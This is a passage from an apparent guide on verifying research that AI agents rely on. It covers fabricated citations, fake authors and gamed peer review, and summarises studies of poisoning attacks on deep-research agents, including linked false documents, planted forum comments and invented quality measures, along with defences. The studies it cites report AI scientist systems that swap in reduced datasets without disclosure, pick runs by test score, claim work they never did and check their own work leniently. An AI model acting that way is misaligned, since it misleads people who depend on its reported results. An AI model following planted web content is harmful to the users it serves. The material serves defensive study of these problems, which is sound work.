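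A more serious limit is that the attacker did not know about the audit. The audit's instructions are now public, and someone who has read them can remove obvious anomalies and tone down the README. Zhou and colleagues tested a detector of planted instructions, and it caught far fewer once the attacker knew about it. The audit could become less effective in the same way. Comparison with other datasets should hold up best against a prepared attacker, but on a new question there may be no other datasets, or the attacker may have posted those too.

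All three models have since been succeeded by newer ones. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) later tested a related problem by corrupting the values that tools returned to agents analysing data. In its case studies, an agent could express doubt about a corrupted value and still give the corrupted answer, much as the AI reviewers did with fabricated papers. Regrouping the raw data or rejoining the tables could restore the right answer.

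Recalculation worked there because the underlying data were sound. If the dataset is poisoned, an agent that recalculates carefully will get the same false result. An operator should therefore require an agent that expresses doubt to act on it, and to find another source when it doubts the data themselves.

### What a finished paper leaves out

Results can also be false without anyone forging them, because an AI system reported its own work badly. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers. The researchers invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes so that no model could know the answers from training. They also secretly flipped 20 or 30% of the test labels, so even a perfect method would score only about 80 or 70%, respectively.

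In four of 20 runs, the AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97 and 100% after testing its method on a reduced or invented dataset. It had not used the test labels. Some of the finished papers did not mention the dataset substitution. Agent Laboratory made the same kind of substitution in two of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper.

Both systems also let test scores influence which experiment they report. Test data should be used only for the final measurement, because choosing the best of many test scores favours lucky results. In one experiment, the researchers gave each system five candidate projects and swapped the test scores, so that the worst candidate in training and validation had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 then chose that candidate 49% of the time, although it had never done so before the swap. Readers of the resulting paper see one good result and cannot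 tell how many others the system discarded.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah then tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash could detect four kinds of fault, using 200 projects for each, half of them faulty. Given only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Given the code and run logs (records a program keeps as it runs) as well, it was right 74% of the time. Accuracy rose most for data leakage, where test data had got into training, from 46% to 80%. The model still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, so a flag is only a reason to look further. The researchers also planted some of the faults themselves and changed the logs to match, which may have made those faults easier to detect than natural ones.

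The newest agents still have this problem, though the best have improved. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. For each original paper, one of its authors, usually a scientist at a US national laboratory, proposed the direction and set the conditions for success. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed an integrity check and none met all the conditions. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 some numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done.

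A paper failed if it broke even one rule on integrity, so the count of 114 failures may overstate the problem. But six of the nine agents would still have had no passes if papers had needed to satisfy only 90% of the rules. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four.

GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its good result may reflect bias in its own favour. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again. Claude passed 12 of them, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six, but both found the fewest faults in the papers by OpenAI's agents. The broad ranking of the developers is therefore fairly credible, but the number of failures depends on the judge.

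Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers back to the agents' files. They labelled 256 numbers by hand and found 53 reported results without proper support. Of these, 47 were real values reported as something else, and only six were missing from the files. One agent had reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another had presented the time a step took, 1.57 seconds, as a measure of computing overhead. These errors look more like careless record-keeping than invention, but they do the same harm to someone who relies on the numbers.

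The agents were poor at catching these faults themselves. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found overly lenient self-checking in 58. Claude Fable 5, for example, wrote a program to check that all its experiments had finished. The agent copied the list of experiments from the program that launched them, which had left out four that were in the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 complete, and the agent kept relying on the checker in later reviews.

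### An order of checks for one machine learning paper

These findings suggest checking an empirical machine learning paper in this order: code, seeds, logs, arithmetic, and comparison with other datasets. Checking every number would take too long, so it is better to pick the two or three results that a decision depends on and follow each through all five steps.

Checking should start with the code, because it determines what else can be checked. The first step is to find the script that produced the main result and work backwards from it. The script should load the full dataset named in the paper, and the training steps should match the description of the method. The test data should not be used for training or for choosing between versions. A result typed directly into the code is a bad sign, but Lee and colleagues found this in only two of 135 papers, so a search for typed-in results would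 miss nearly all the problems. Reading the code is enough for this step. Anyone who also runs it should use an isolated machine, since the code comes from a stranger.

A reported gain can also come from choosing the best random seed. A seed is the number that sets a program's random choices, so the same method gets slightly different scores with different seeds. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically beat the average by about 1.5 points. Reporting only that run can make a method that does nothing look like an improvement. The paper should give the number of seeds and the spread of the results, and the competing methods should have had as many tries as the new one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an Epoch AI study in which agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset.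 Little of the claimed improvement remained without this selection.

If a paper's logs have been released, a reviewer should trace each chosen number to the run that produced it and check that the run used the model, dataset, measure and set of seeds given in the paper. Searching the files for the value is not enough. Large result files contain so many numbers that such a search accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported values in the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues. The logs should also show as many seeds and training rounds as the paper reports. In one paper, the agent claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs recorded 320. The reviewer should also look for runs that are missing from the paper, since these may be failures that somebody left out. To check that the work is complete, the reviewer should compare it with the original plan, not with a list that the agent made later.

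Software can do part of this tracing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that searches the result files for a number from the paper and compares the words around it in both places. The program then repeats the search with slightly different numbers, and certifies the original only if it matches better than all of them. Of 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correctly sourced. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest turned out to be fine, so a missing certificate is not evidence of fraud.

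A language model can check more than the program can, but it more often makes the dangerous mistake of accepting an unsupported number. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, and the program accepted seven. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were supported. It is reasonable to let through the numbers that both accept and send the rest to a person, along with the file and line where each value was found. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a broader audit of the same type, which compares the claims in a generated paper with its code, outputs and bibliography.

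Arithmetic can be checked without any files, so it is the place to start when the authors have released nothing. The GRIM test, developed for psychology, looks for averages that are impossible given the sample size, and the same idea works for accuracy. On a benchmark of 200 questions, each answer is worth half a percentage point, so a single run can score 83.5% or 84.0%, but never 83.7%. An average over three runs can be 83.7%, because 502 correct answers out of 600 is 83.67%. A paper that reports 83.7% from one run on 200 questions therefore contains an error somewhere.

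An agent can just as easily check that the improvement in the abstract matches the difference in the table, that the groups add up to the total, and that no score exceeds what is possible, as 100% does when 30% of the test labels are wrong. Such errors are common in honest work. A program called statcheck recalculated about 250,000 published significance values in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. One arithmetic error is therefore a weak sign of fabrication, but it is a good reason not to use the number until someone has explained it. Passing these checks is even weaker evidence that the results are real, because invented results can easily add up.

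The last step is to compare the result with data from elsewhere. If the paper uses a public dataset, the agent should download the original from its official source and check that the two are identical. If the paper's version has additions, the agent should look at those first. An agent could have exposed the false hiring dataset by looking up a few of its studies dated after 2021, which did not exist. The paper's scores for established methods should be close to those in other papers. If there is another dataset on the same question, the agent should check that it doesn't come from the same people or copy the same source, then test whether the main finding appears there too.

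Many papers will fail at the first step because their authors released no code, and most of those authors have done nothing wrong. It is sensible to treat the claim as unverified rather than false. For a minor point in a literature review, arithmetic and a quick comparison may be enough. If several weeks of experiments depend on the claim, it is worth asking the authors for their logs.

A forger could also produce code, seeds and logs that agree with each other, perhaps with the help of an AI agent. This takes more work than inventing a table of results, and each additional file is another chance to make a mistake. But if the forger makes no mistakes and no other data exist, the paper will pass all five checks, and only repeating the experiment independently could reveal the fraud.

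## Judging citations, authors and peer review as signs of credibility

An agent may read hundreds of papers for one question, and few will get a full check of their code, logs and data. For the rest, the agent or its operator must rely on quicker signs of credibility, such as the reference list, the citation count, the authors' names and acceptance by a journal or conference. Most of these signs once took years of work to acquire. Someone can now fake them all for $500 or less, so they are weak evidence that a paper is sound. They can still help expose a fake, because many people who fake papers are careless.

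### References

A reference list shows that the authors know the earlier work and lets readers trace a claim to its origin. Language models can write a plausible list in seconds, but some of the works on it may not exist. *Fabricated citations*, a letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published in The Lancet in May 2026, counted such citations in biomedicine. Their software extracted 125.6 million references from 2,471,758 open-access papers and checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed number, according to HealthDay (2026). It found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 papers.

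Fabricated citations rose more than twelvefold, from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, Topaz told the Chinese journalist Lin Zichen (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Retraction Watch reports that the share of papers with at least one rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 to one in 277. The rise steepened in mid-2024. That fits the spread of chatbots, given that a biomedical paper takes 100 to 200 days to appear, but the letter doesn't establish a cause. Topaz told ThePrint that "98.4% of the papers we flagged remain in the literature without correction."

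The true numbers are probably higher. A nonexistent work has no PubMed number of its own, so many fabricated citations may be among the 23% of references that the software skipped. The team also estimated how many of its flags were right but not how many fabrications it missed, according to Practical Neurology.

Machine learning has the same problem. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, listed 100 invented citations in 53 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025. That is roughly 1% of the accepted papers, judging by the acceptance rate. GPTZero's Edward Tian told Fortune (2026) that about half of the 53 papers were probably AI-generated or relied heavily on AI.

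A single fabricated citation is poor evidence of fraud. Topaz began the audit after a chatbot put one in his own commentary. He had checked the references himself and missed it, and a journal editor caught it. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* describes an editorial, coauthored by the journal's own editors, in which at least nine of 31 references were wrong or nonexistent. The number of fabrications matters, though. In the worst paper Topaz described, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, with the names of real experts in the field and believable dates. Whoever wrote that paper can't have based it on the literature it cites.

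Review articles have 16.7 fabricated citations per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. This is a problem for research agents because a review is a natural place to start on a new subject.

### Citation counts

A paper's citation count is the number of other papers in the same index that cite it. It reflects attention, which has some connection with quality, but people also cite work to criticise it, and an index that accepts almost anything will count citations from papers nobody has vetted.

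An author with no readers can produce a respectable citation record. Twenty preprints that each cite the other nineteen give their author 380 citations and an h-index of 19, meaning 19 papers with at least 19 citations each. Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), used AI-written papers to build a profile for a researcher who did not exist. They also bought 50 citations from a commercial service for $300.

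Journals can raise their standing in a similar way. *The Great Journal Heist*, a blog post by a technology speaker, describes how three fake journals reached the top ten of Scopus's philosophy ranking, largely by citing each other. Many other journals simply advertise a dubious "impact factor", the usual measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) links to a report that 20,000 journals do this.

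The citation count is therefore of little use, but the list of citing papers is worth checking. A citation from a group that tried the method and reports its own results is real evidence, and one such paper should outweigh fifty that mention the work in passing. A new alignment preprint will often have no citations, which shows only that it is new.

### Names that nobody has, and names that belong to someone else

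An author's name links a paper to a record of earlier work and to a person with a reputation to lose, but only if that person exists. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked language models to make up experts and found that the models repeatedly used the same few names. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds of its answers and often paired it with Marcus Chen. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers.

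The same names turn up in scholarly databases. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, for papers from two journals that do not exist and found 1,655. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the search had not used her name. Each record had a genuine DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles. Maiberg (2026) points out in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* that anyone with a free Zenodo account can get one.

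The records listed publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but the DOI registry's timestamps show that 99% of them were registered in March and April 2026. A backdated paper could also mislead a judge like the one Chen and colleagues tried, which rejects proposals that resemble earlier work.

None of the 1,655 records had appeared in Semantic Scholar, a large index of papers, by May 2026. But any index that collects DOIs automatically could add them, and Semantic Scholar already listed two other papers by one of the invented authors. Schubert (2025), in *"Ghost authors" at Stockholm University in OpenAlex*, reported a similar problem in another widely used index.

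A blocklist of suspicious names would be a mistake, because there are real people called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, and newer models use the names less. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, chose Elena Vasquez in only 6% of its answers. Comparing dates is a better test. If a paper claims to be from 2021 but its DOI is from 2026, the agent should look for the original publication. Scholars do upload their old papers years later, but those records normally link to the publisher's version. None of the 1,655 false records had such a link.

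A fake paper is harder to deal with when it carries a real academic's name. Asaf (2026), in *“AI Slop” Papers Published Under Prominent Academics’ Names*, a Times Higher Education investigation, describes three little-known journals that share an editor in chief. One of them has published dozens of papers under the names of well-known academics, including Fei-Fei Li and Christopher Manning of Stanford and Michael I. Jordan and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Several of the academics named in the journals confirmed that they had not written the papers or agreed to the use of their names. The Chinese technology site Jiqizhixin, in *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者* (2026), also names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng as victims.

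Hinton, Bengio and Russell are among the best-known scientists who warn about the dangers of AI, so a filter that favours work by prominent safety researchers would favour these papers. The journals probably wanted money rather than influence, since they charge publication fees and famous names may attract paying authors. The papers seem too empty to mislead anyone about a particular question, and there is no report of an agent relying on one. But adding a name is easy, and someone who wanted to spread a specific false claim could do the same.

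Google Scholar notified Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, of a new paper under his name. He had not written it, though it was loosely related to his research. An agent checking Google Scholar for confirmation would have found the false paper listed as his. When Said complained, the journal kept the paper online but replaced his name with another author's, and two days later with a third person's. A person checking the agent's source that week would have seen a different author than the agent did, which is one more reason to keep a copy of every file.

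In December 2023 a journal published an article falsely attributed to Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering professor in Athens. The article had a working DOI and gained three citations within months. In *False authorship*, Spinellis later examined the 53 articles in the journal with the fewest in-text citations to other work and judged at least 48 of them to be AI-generated.

### Peer review

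Acceptance by a good journal or conference means that a few specialists found a paper plausible and worth publishing. These reviewers rarely rerun experiments, and the NeurIPS papers with invented citations suggest that they don't always look up the references either. The label "peer-reviewed" is weaker evidence than acceptance by a good journal, because a journal can apply it to itself, as the three in Asaf's report do. Those journals charge $10 to $200 per paper and display archives going back several years, although they registered their web addresses in 2026.

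Language models now write some of the reviews at serious conferences. According to Gal and colleagues, the detection company Pangram estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. Research agents may also ask a model to rate the papers they find. Hidden prompts and fabricated results can both fool these models, but Gal and colleagues showed in June 2026 that an author can fool them without using either.

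The researchers changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text in a typical conference paper. In each of up to five rounds, a language model wrote four new versions, an AI reviewer scored each one six times, and the best version became the starting point for the next round. The researchers tried three strategies. One kept the meaning the same, another wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and the third exaggerated the paper's contribution. They then had the AI reviewer assess the paper eight times with the old abstract and eight times with the new one, and counted the attack as a success if the average score rose by a statistically significant amount.

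At least one of the three strategies succeeded about 38% of the time on 80 rejected conference papers. The successful abstracts raised the score by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The success rate was over 50% among papers that the AI reviewer had at first clearly rejected. The reviewers also gave higher marks for soundness, although the experiments were the same. One optimisation took about five minutes and cost about $1, so trying all three strategies would presumably cost about $3.

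The 38% somewhat overstates the attack's success. Each test had a 5% chance of finding an improvement where there was none, and with three attempts per paper that chance rises to as much as 14%. Both reviewers were also small, cheap models. On 20 papers from Nature Communications, the summary-based strategy succeeded on four (20%) with Gemini and one (5%) with GPT-5.4 Mini. Longer papers may be harder to manipulate this way because the abstract is a smaller part of them. Still, the attack often worked on a model other than the one used to write the abstract, so an attacker wouldn't need to know which model an agent uses.

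Other experiments support this. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, raised AI review scores by having a language model rewrite each paper once, without any optimisation. They call this "paper laundering", and it breaks no current conference rule, since authors may use AI to improve their prose. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes a study of over 500 unpublished preprints in which changes of presentation alone improved the scores, and another study in which assertive claims of novelty generally raised AI scores and cautious ones lowered them. An agent that ranks papers by a model's rating may therefore favour those that claim novelty more assertively.

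An agent therefore shouldn't use an AI review score as a measure of quality unless the operator has tested how much the wording changes the score. One possible defence is to remove the abstract and have a separate model write a plain summary of the methods and results for the reviewer to read. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it wouldn't help against exaggeration in the rest of the paper.

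### When every sign is good

The cost of faking a full set of signs is low enough for almost anyone.

| Sign | Way to fake it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A full list of references | Let a language model write it, or copy a real one | Almost nothing |
| 50 citations | Buy them | $300 |
| A respected author | Add the name without asking | Nothing |
| A DOI and an early date | Register a backdated record | Nothing |
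| A "peer-reviewed" journal | Pay the fee | $10–200 |
| A better AI review score | Optimise the abstract | $1–3 |

The total comes to between about $310 and $505, less than the median price of a first-author place on a paper-mill paper.

Readers often recognise a fake because its signs of credibility don't match. In *What can one believe?*, Fung (2026) looked into a profile on the preprint server SSRN that credited Nicholas Polson, a professor at the University of Chicago, with 262 papers. Fung became suspicious because the papers had about seven thousand downloads in total but no citations. If someone had spent $300 on citations, the profile would have looked more normal.

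This is why several faked signs that agree are worse than one. A famous name on a paper nobody has cited gives a reader reason to look further. If the citations, journal and date all fit the name, the reader no longer has that reason, and an agent is likely to treat each sign as separate support for the others, even though they may all come from the same person. One false sign can also produce the next without a deliberate plan, as when Google Scholar added the false paper to Said's profile. If an operator tells an agent to accept any paper with four good signs out of six, an attacker can get a false paper accepted by buying four of them.

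### The case against filtering by prestige

Restricting the agent to leading journals, major conferences and authors with long records would keep out most of the junk, but it would also keep out a lot of honest people. An academic writing in Times Higher Education looked at the 58 articles that a low-prestige journal published in 2022. Very few came from the rich G7 countries or from top universities, and many read like research notes. The academic concluded that the authors were mostly victims of the pressure to publish and the difficulty of getting into respected journals, and that penalising them would be wrong.

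An agent that accepted only peer-reviewed work would miss more in alignment research than in most fields, because so much of it appears outside journals. Chen and colleagues published their study as a preprint and a blog post. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, appeared as a preprint and a series of forum posts. It introduced the idea that a model might behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later.

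A prestige filter could also make a shared mistake harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues worry about ten papers that all rest on the same wrong theory. If the best-known researchers in a small field hold that theory, anyone who disagrees is fairly likely to be too little known to pass the filter.

Some use of reputation is still sensible when time is short. A researcher who has published reliable experiments for ten years has earned some trust, provided that the paper is really theirs. A lack of citations or a well-known author should count very little against a paper, because neither is suspicious. False signs of credibility, such as a listed co-author who has never heard of the paper, should count heavily against it.

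How much an author's identity matters also depends on how the agent will use the source. It matters little when an unknown blogger proposes a training method that the agent can try in half an hour. But if the agent plans to rely on an experiment without repeating it, the agent needs to know who did the work and whether they can be held accountable for it.

### Checks that are harder to fake

The easiest way to check authorship is to find the author's own page and see whether it lists the paper. Fung followed the link to working papers on Polson's University of Chicago home page and reached a different SSRN profile with 16 papers, the newest from 2018. The agent should find the author's page through the university's website rather than through a link in the paper, because a forger controls what the paper links to. An automatically compiled profile doesn't count as the author's own page. Many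 researchers update their pages late or never, so a missing paper is a reason to ask about it but doesn't prove forgery. Fung could not establish who had created the larger profile.

An operator can check whether a listed author really wrote a paper by emailing them at an address from their university's site. Jure Leskovec, a Stanford professor, learned that a journal had published a paper under his name only when a reporter wrote to him about it. An operator can't check every source this way, but it is worth doing when weeks of experiments depend on one paper.

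Questioning authors can reveal whether they understand their own paper. Nihar Shah, an editor of the machine learning journal TMLR, picked ten submissions that he was about to reject and invited their authors to talk about them. Jiqizhixin's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) reports that he discussed seven of the papers with their authors, who couldn't answer basic questions about three of them, such as what problem the paper addressed or what a symbol meant. Because he had chosen doubtful papers, the proportion can't be generalized to all submissions. Times Higher Education's *Researchers submitting AI-assisted papers they 'don't understand'* (2026) reports that a computer science journal editor is developing an AI system to put such questions to authors. This would catch people who haven't read their own paper, but it would be less effective against a forger who has studied it.

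References are easier to check because software can do most of the checking. It should look up each title in at least two indexes and compare the authors and year. A working link isn't enough, since the 1,655 false Zenodo records all had one. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the index check would have caught the winning mini-paper that gave a preprint the wrong title and year. The study's 1,601 mini-papers cite at least five works each, and a program could easily look up those 8,000 or more references.

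The program should distinguish mistakes in real references from fabricated references. Topaz mentions earlier research in which about a quarter of references in medical papers contained a mistake, and a wrong page number is no reason to distrust a result. False alarms are also a problem in large audits. If the software in the Lancet audit had wrongly flagged just one reference in 10,000, it would have raised about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabrications it reported. The same error rate would cause a false alarm in about one in 200 papers with 50 references each, and a person can check those by hand.

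The last check is whether the cited work supports the claim. It takes the most effort, because someone has to open the work and find the passage. The three researchers who cited the bixonimania preprints needed only to read the methods section to learn that the paper was made up. An agent can start by copying out the sentence it believes supports the claim. Ordinary software can then confirm that the sentence appears in the cited file, which leaves a person to judge only whether it supports the claim. For most papers, it is enough to check the two or three references on which the main argument rests.

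If the cited work only repeats the claim from another source, the agent should follow the citations back to the original data. A careful forger will cite real work and describe it accurately, as some of the papers by invented authors apparently do with the chemistry literature. Accurate references of this kind are no evidence for the new result.

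## Keeping what an agent reads from redirecting its research

A paper can pass every check on its data, references and authors and still mislead an agent by changing what it searches for next. If a page the agent reads early describes the subject in unusual terms, the agent may use those terms in its next searches. Those searches then favour pages that use the same terms, and the agent may take them as confirmation of the first page.

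One source can shape a whole report this way without stating a conclusion itself. Three studies from 2026 tested this with different kinds of false material: linked documents, short comments on popular pages, and an invented measure of quality. The researchers gave the material to agents in closed test environments rather than posting it on the live web.

### Linked documents that steer the next question

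In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked GPT Researcher, an open-source agent that runs a first search and uses the results to split the user's question into smaller ones. They gave it sets of five false documents. Each document argued for one step of a story and cited the earlier steps as established, so the set looked like several sources reaching the same conclusion. In one set, the story was that magnetic fusion had failed and a rival approach called sonofusion was taking over. When asked about the state of commercial fusion, the agent began to investigate sonofusion, and 77% of its smaller questions followed the false story.

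The full test had 25 questions, each with its own five documents. For every search, the researchers mixed the false documents with real web results and ranked them together. The agent received only the highest-ranked results, so a false document could reach it only by displacing a genuine one.

To measure the damage, Pan and colleagues took 30 claims from each report and had a language model mark those that matched the false documents. They gave each claim a weight, from 4 for a plain fact to 8 for a claim that frames the whole subject:

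score = total weight of matching claims / total weight of all claims

Framing claims count twice as much as factual claims, so in a report with 20 factual claims and 10 framing claims, five false factual claims would give a score of 12.5%, and five false framing claims would give 25%. The researchers chose these weights, but other weightings led to the same conclusions. Human checkers agreed with the model's matches in 95% of 300 cases.

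With five false documents, the average score was 26.4%. On a subset of ten questions, the score was 38.5% when the documents built on each other and 27.9% when they didn't. The share of false factual claims stayed the same, so the links between the documents mainly affected how the agent explained and framed the subject.

Pan and colleagues then tested whether the damage came from the agent's plan or from the amount of false evidence. They saved the lists of smaller questions from runs with one false document and from runs with five, and reused each list while varying how many false documents the later searches could find.

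| List of questions taken from | One false document in later searches | Five false documents in later searches |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with one false document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Runs with five false documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the first list, four extra false documents made no difference, because the agent rarely searched for anything they contained. The second list raised the score by 8.7 points even with only one false document. The set-up that gave 29.5% is nearly the same as the main experiment, which gave 26.4%, so differences of about three points may be chance. The second list's effect is well above that, which is good evidence that the plan matters more than the number of false documents.

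More rounds of research made the false material harder to recognise, though they did not steadily raise the score. After two rounds on industrial policy, the agent presented the invented theory as a recent challenge to the idea of a neutral market. After four, it stated parts of the theory as ordinary facts and measurements.

### Short comments on pages that agents keep finding

An attacker can't predict an agent's searches but may not need to, because different searches often return the same pages. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, using 176 questions on 11 everyday topics, such as dating apps and cancelling a broadband contract. Sites where anyone can post, such as Reddit and YouTube, supplied 17 to 23% of the pages. OmniThink retrieved the same video for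 all 11 questions in a product comparison.

The researchers found the page of this kind that each agent retrieved most often for a topic. They added about 13 words recommending an invented product or service to its snippet, the few lines of text that accompany a search result. The words had an effect only if the agent's own search returned the page:

share of reports naming the product = share of runs in which the search returned the page × share of those runs in which the report named the product

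For Co-STORM, this is 60.6% × 50.6%, or about 31%. The researchers also tried altering every page from one forum and adding about 130 words to the end of three full discussion threads.

| Share of reports naming the invented product | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page altered, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| One page altered, runs that returned it | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
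| Whole forum altered, all runs | 40.7% | 51.4% | 20.0% |
| Whole forum altered, runs that returned it | 61.0% | 56.9% | 23.1% |
| Three full threads altered, all runs | 18.8% | 30.7% | 18.3% |
| Three full threads altered, runs that returned one | 52.5% | 40.6% | 29.7% |

The study's abstract describes the figures in the last row, 30 to 53%, as citation rates for a poisoned forum. The detailed results show that they are the share of reports naming the product, counting only runs in which the search returned at least one of three altered threads. Across all runs the share was 18 to 31%. The abstract also says that 38 to 51% of reports cited a single altered page, and Luo and colleagues repeat this in their survey. That range is again the share naming the product in runs where the search returned the page. Even the lower figures are high for text that made up 0.5 to 4% of what the agents retrieved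 from full threads.

The agents' designs explain some of the differences. Co-STORM puts every snippet it retrieves into its notes, where later steps can use it. OmniThink picks the three most relevant passages for each section of its report, which filters out some of the false text.

After a draft of the study appeared, moderators of medical supplement forums said people were already using their pages to try to manipulate AI answers. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM, and 10% of its reports mentioned a compound that does not exist.

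### A new measure that favours one option

Luo and colleagues tested an attack they call agenda seeding. The attacker invents a measure of quality, describes it as something most reviews overlook, and publishes results in which the option they want to promote does well on it, without ever claiming that this option is the best overall.

They made up five products in each of 20 categories, such as power stations and robot vacuums, and scored them on four ordinary criteria. One product led on three of the four, so the right answer was clear. The attacker wanted the agent to choose the third-best product. The agent searched a closed collection of generated pages in three rounds, proposing new searches after each of the first two, and then ranked the products.

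The attacker used three pages. One was a buying guide that agreed with the usual ranking, added a passage about the invented measure and did not mention the attacker's product. The other two, a laboratory report and a technical explainer, showed that product far ahead on the measure. For comparison, Luo and colleagues tested three promotional pages that called the same product the best, with and without a planted instruction.

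| Attacker's three pages | Attacker's product chosen, 18 genuine pages per category | Attacker's product chosen, 6 genuine pages |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0% | 6% |
| Promotion and a planted instruction | 5% | 1% |
| An invented measure | 16% | 28% |

Each figure comes from 100 of the experiment's 3,520 runs. Without an attack, the agent always chose the right product. It read the promotional pages in every run but trusted the genuine pages that contradicted them, though these could not contradict a measure their authors had never heard of.

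In 72 to 88% of runs, the agent searched for the invented measure by name. These searches probably increased the damage, but the attack could work without them. When Luo and colleagues allowed only one round of searching, the attacker's success with two of the models fell from 12.5% to 6.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The attacker's test results usually turned up in the first round because they had few genuine pages to compete against.

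In runs with few genuine pages, Qwen3.8-Flash chose the attacker's product 47.5% of the time, Kimi-K3 30% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 7.5%. DeepSeek mentioned the invented measure in every report, but the measure rarely decided its ranking. Operators should want the same from a research agent, since a new measure may be worth reporting even when it is too weak to settle the question.

The following example, including its methods and benchmark, is invented to show how the attack might look in alignment research. Suppose a user asks which of two training methods, A or B, better reduces sycophancy, and the published benchmarks favour A. Someone posts a review that agrees A does better on these benchmarks but adds that they miss "delayed agreement", where a model holds its position at first and gives in after ten messages. Another paper presents a Delayed Agreement Benchmark on which B does much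 better. The agent reads the review, searches for delayed agreement, finds the other paper and recommends B.

Honest researchers also write papers like these. For example, a paper proposing a better measure than the flawed jailbreak benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study would look much like the invented review. An agent that rejected every new measure would therefore miss real improvements.

### Which defences held

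The table gives the main results against linked documents and agenda seeding. Luo and colleagues measured how often the agent chose the attacker's product, averaged over Qwen and DeepSeek. Pan and colleagues used their weighted score on ten questions, so the figures can be compared within a row but not between the two studies.

| Defence | Tested by | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard pages with planted instructions | Luo and colleagues | 20.0% | 20.0% |
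| Discard searches that stray from the original question | Luo and colleagues | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Repeat the original question at each planning step | Pan and colleagues | 38.5% | 18.3% |
| Tell the agent to verify claims | Luo and colleagues | 20.0% | 8.8% |
| Tag evidence that a single site led to | Luo and colleagues | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| The same, when the attacker uses two sites | Luo and colleagues | 18.8% | 17.5% |

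The injection detector caught every page with a planted instruction and had no false positives. It did nothing against agenda seeding, which contains no instructions, and it increased tokens per run by 69%.

Keeping an agent focused on the original question worked for Pan and colleagues but not for Luo and colleagues, who used a different method against a different attack. Pan and colleagues added the original question to the prompt whenever the agent wrote new questions. This halved the damage, and the reports also scored higher on quality, probably because they stayed on topic. The method also lowered the damage score on two other agents, from 7.5% to 4.0% and from 15.9% to 6.6%, though results varied widely between questions.

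Luo and colleagues instead had software measure how similar each new search was to the original question and discard the least similar. This removed 39% of the searches for the invented measure and 9% of normal ones, but the agent's choices did not change. A search about sonofusion moves away from the usual approaches to fusion, but a search for a new way of testing power stations is still about power stations. In the sycophancy example, a search for "delayed agreement" would also look relevant. Repeating the question takes little effort and is worth doing, but it is unlikely to stop an attacker whose false measure fits the question.

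Telling the agent to cross-check its sources cut the attacker's success by more than half. But the agent also picked the right product less often, because it declined more often to recommend one. The share of runs with the right pick fell from 100% to 86% without an attack and from 73% to 66% under attack. In research, "unclear" is a better answer than a false conclusion, but an agent that gives that answer too often is of little use.

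In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined why such prompts help less than one might hope. They gave ten agents 120 shopping questions and a collection of web pages that included false pages about invented brands. The false pages ranged from simple praise for the brand in the simplest version to claims backed by fake ratings, certificates and test reports in the most elaborate one.

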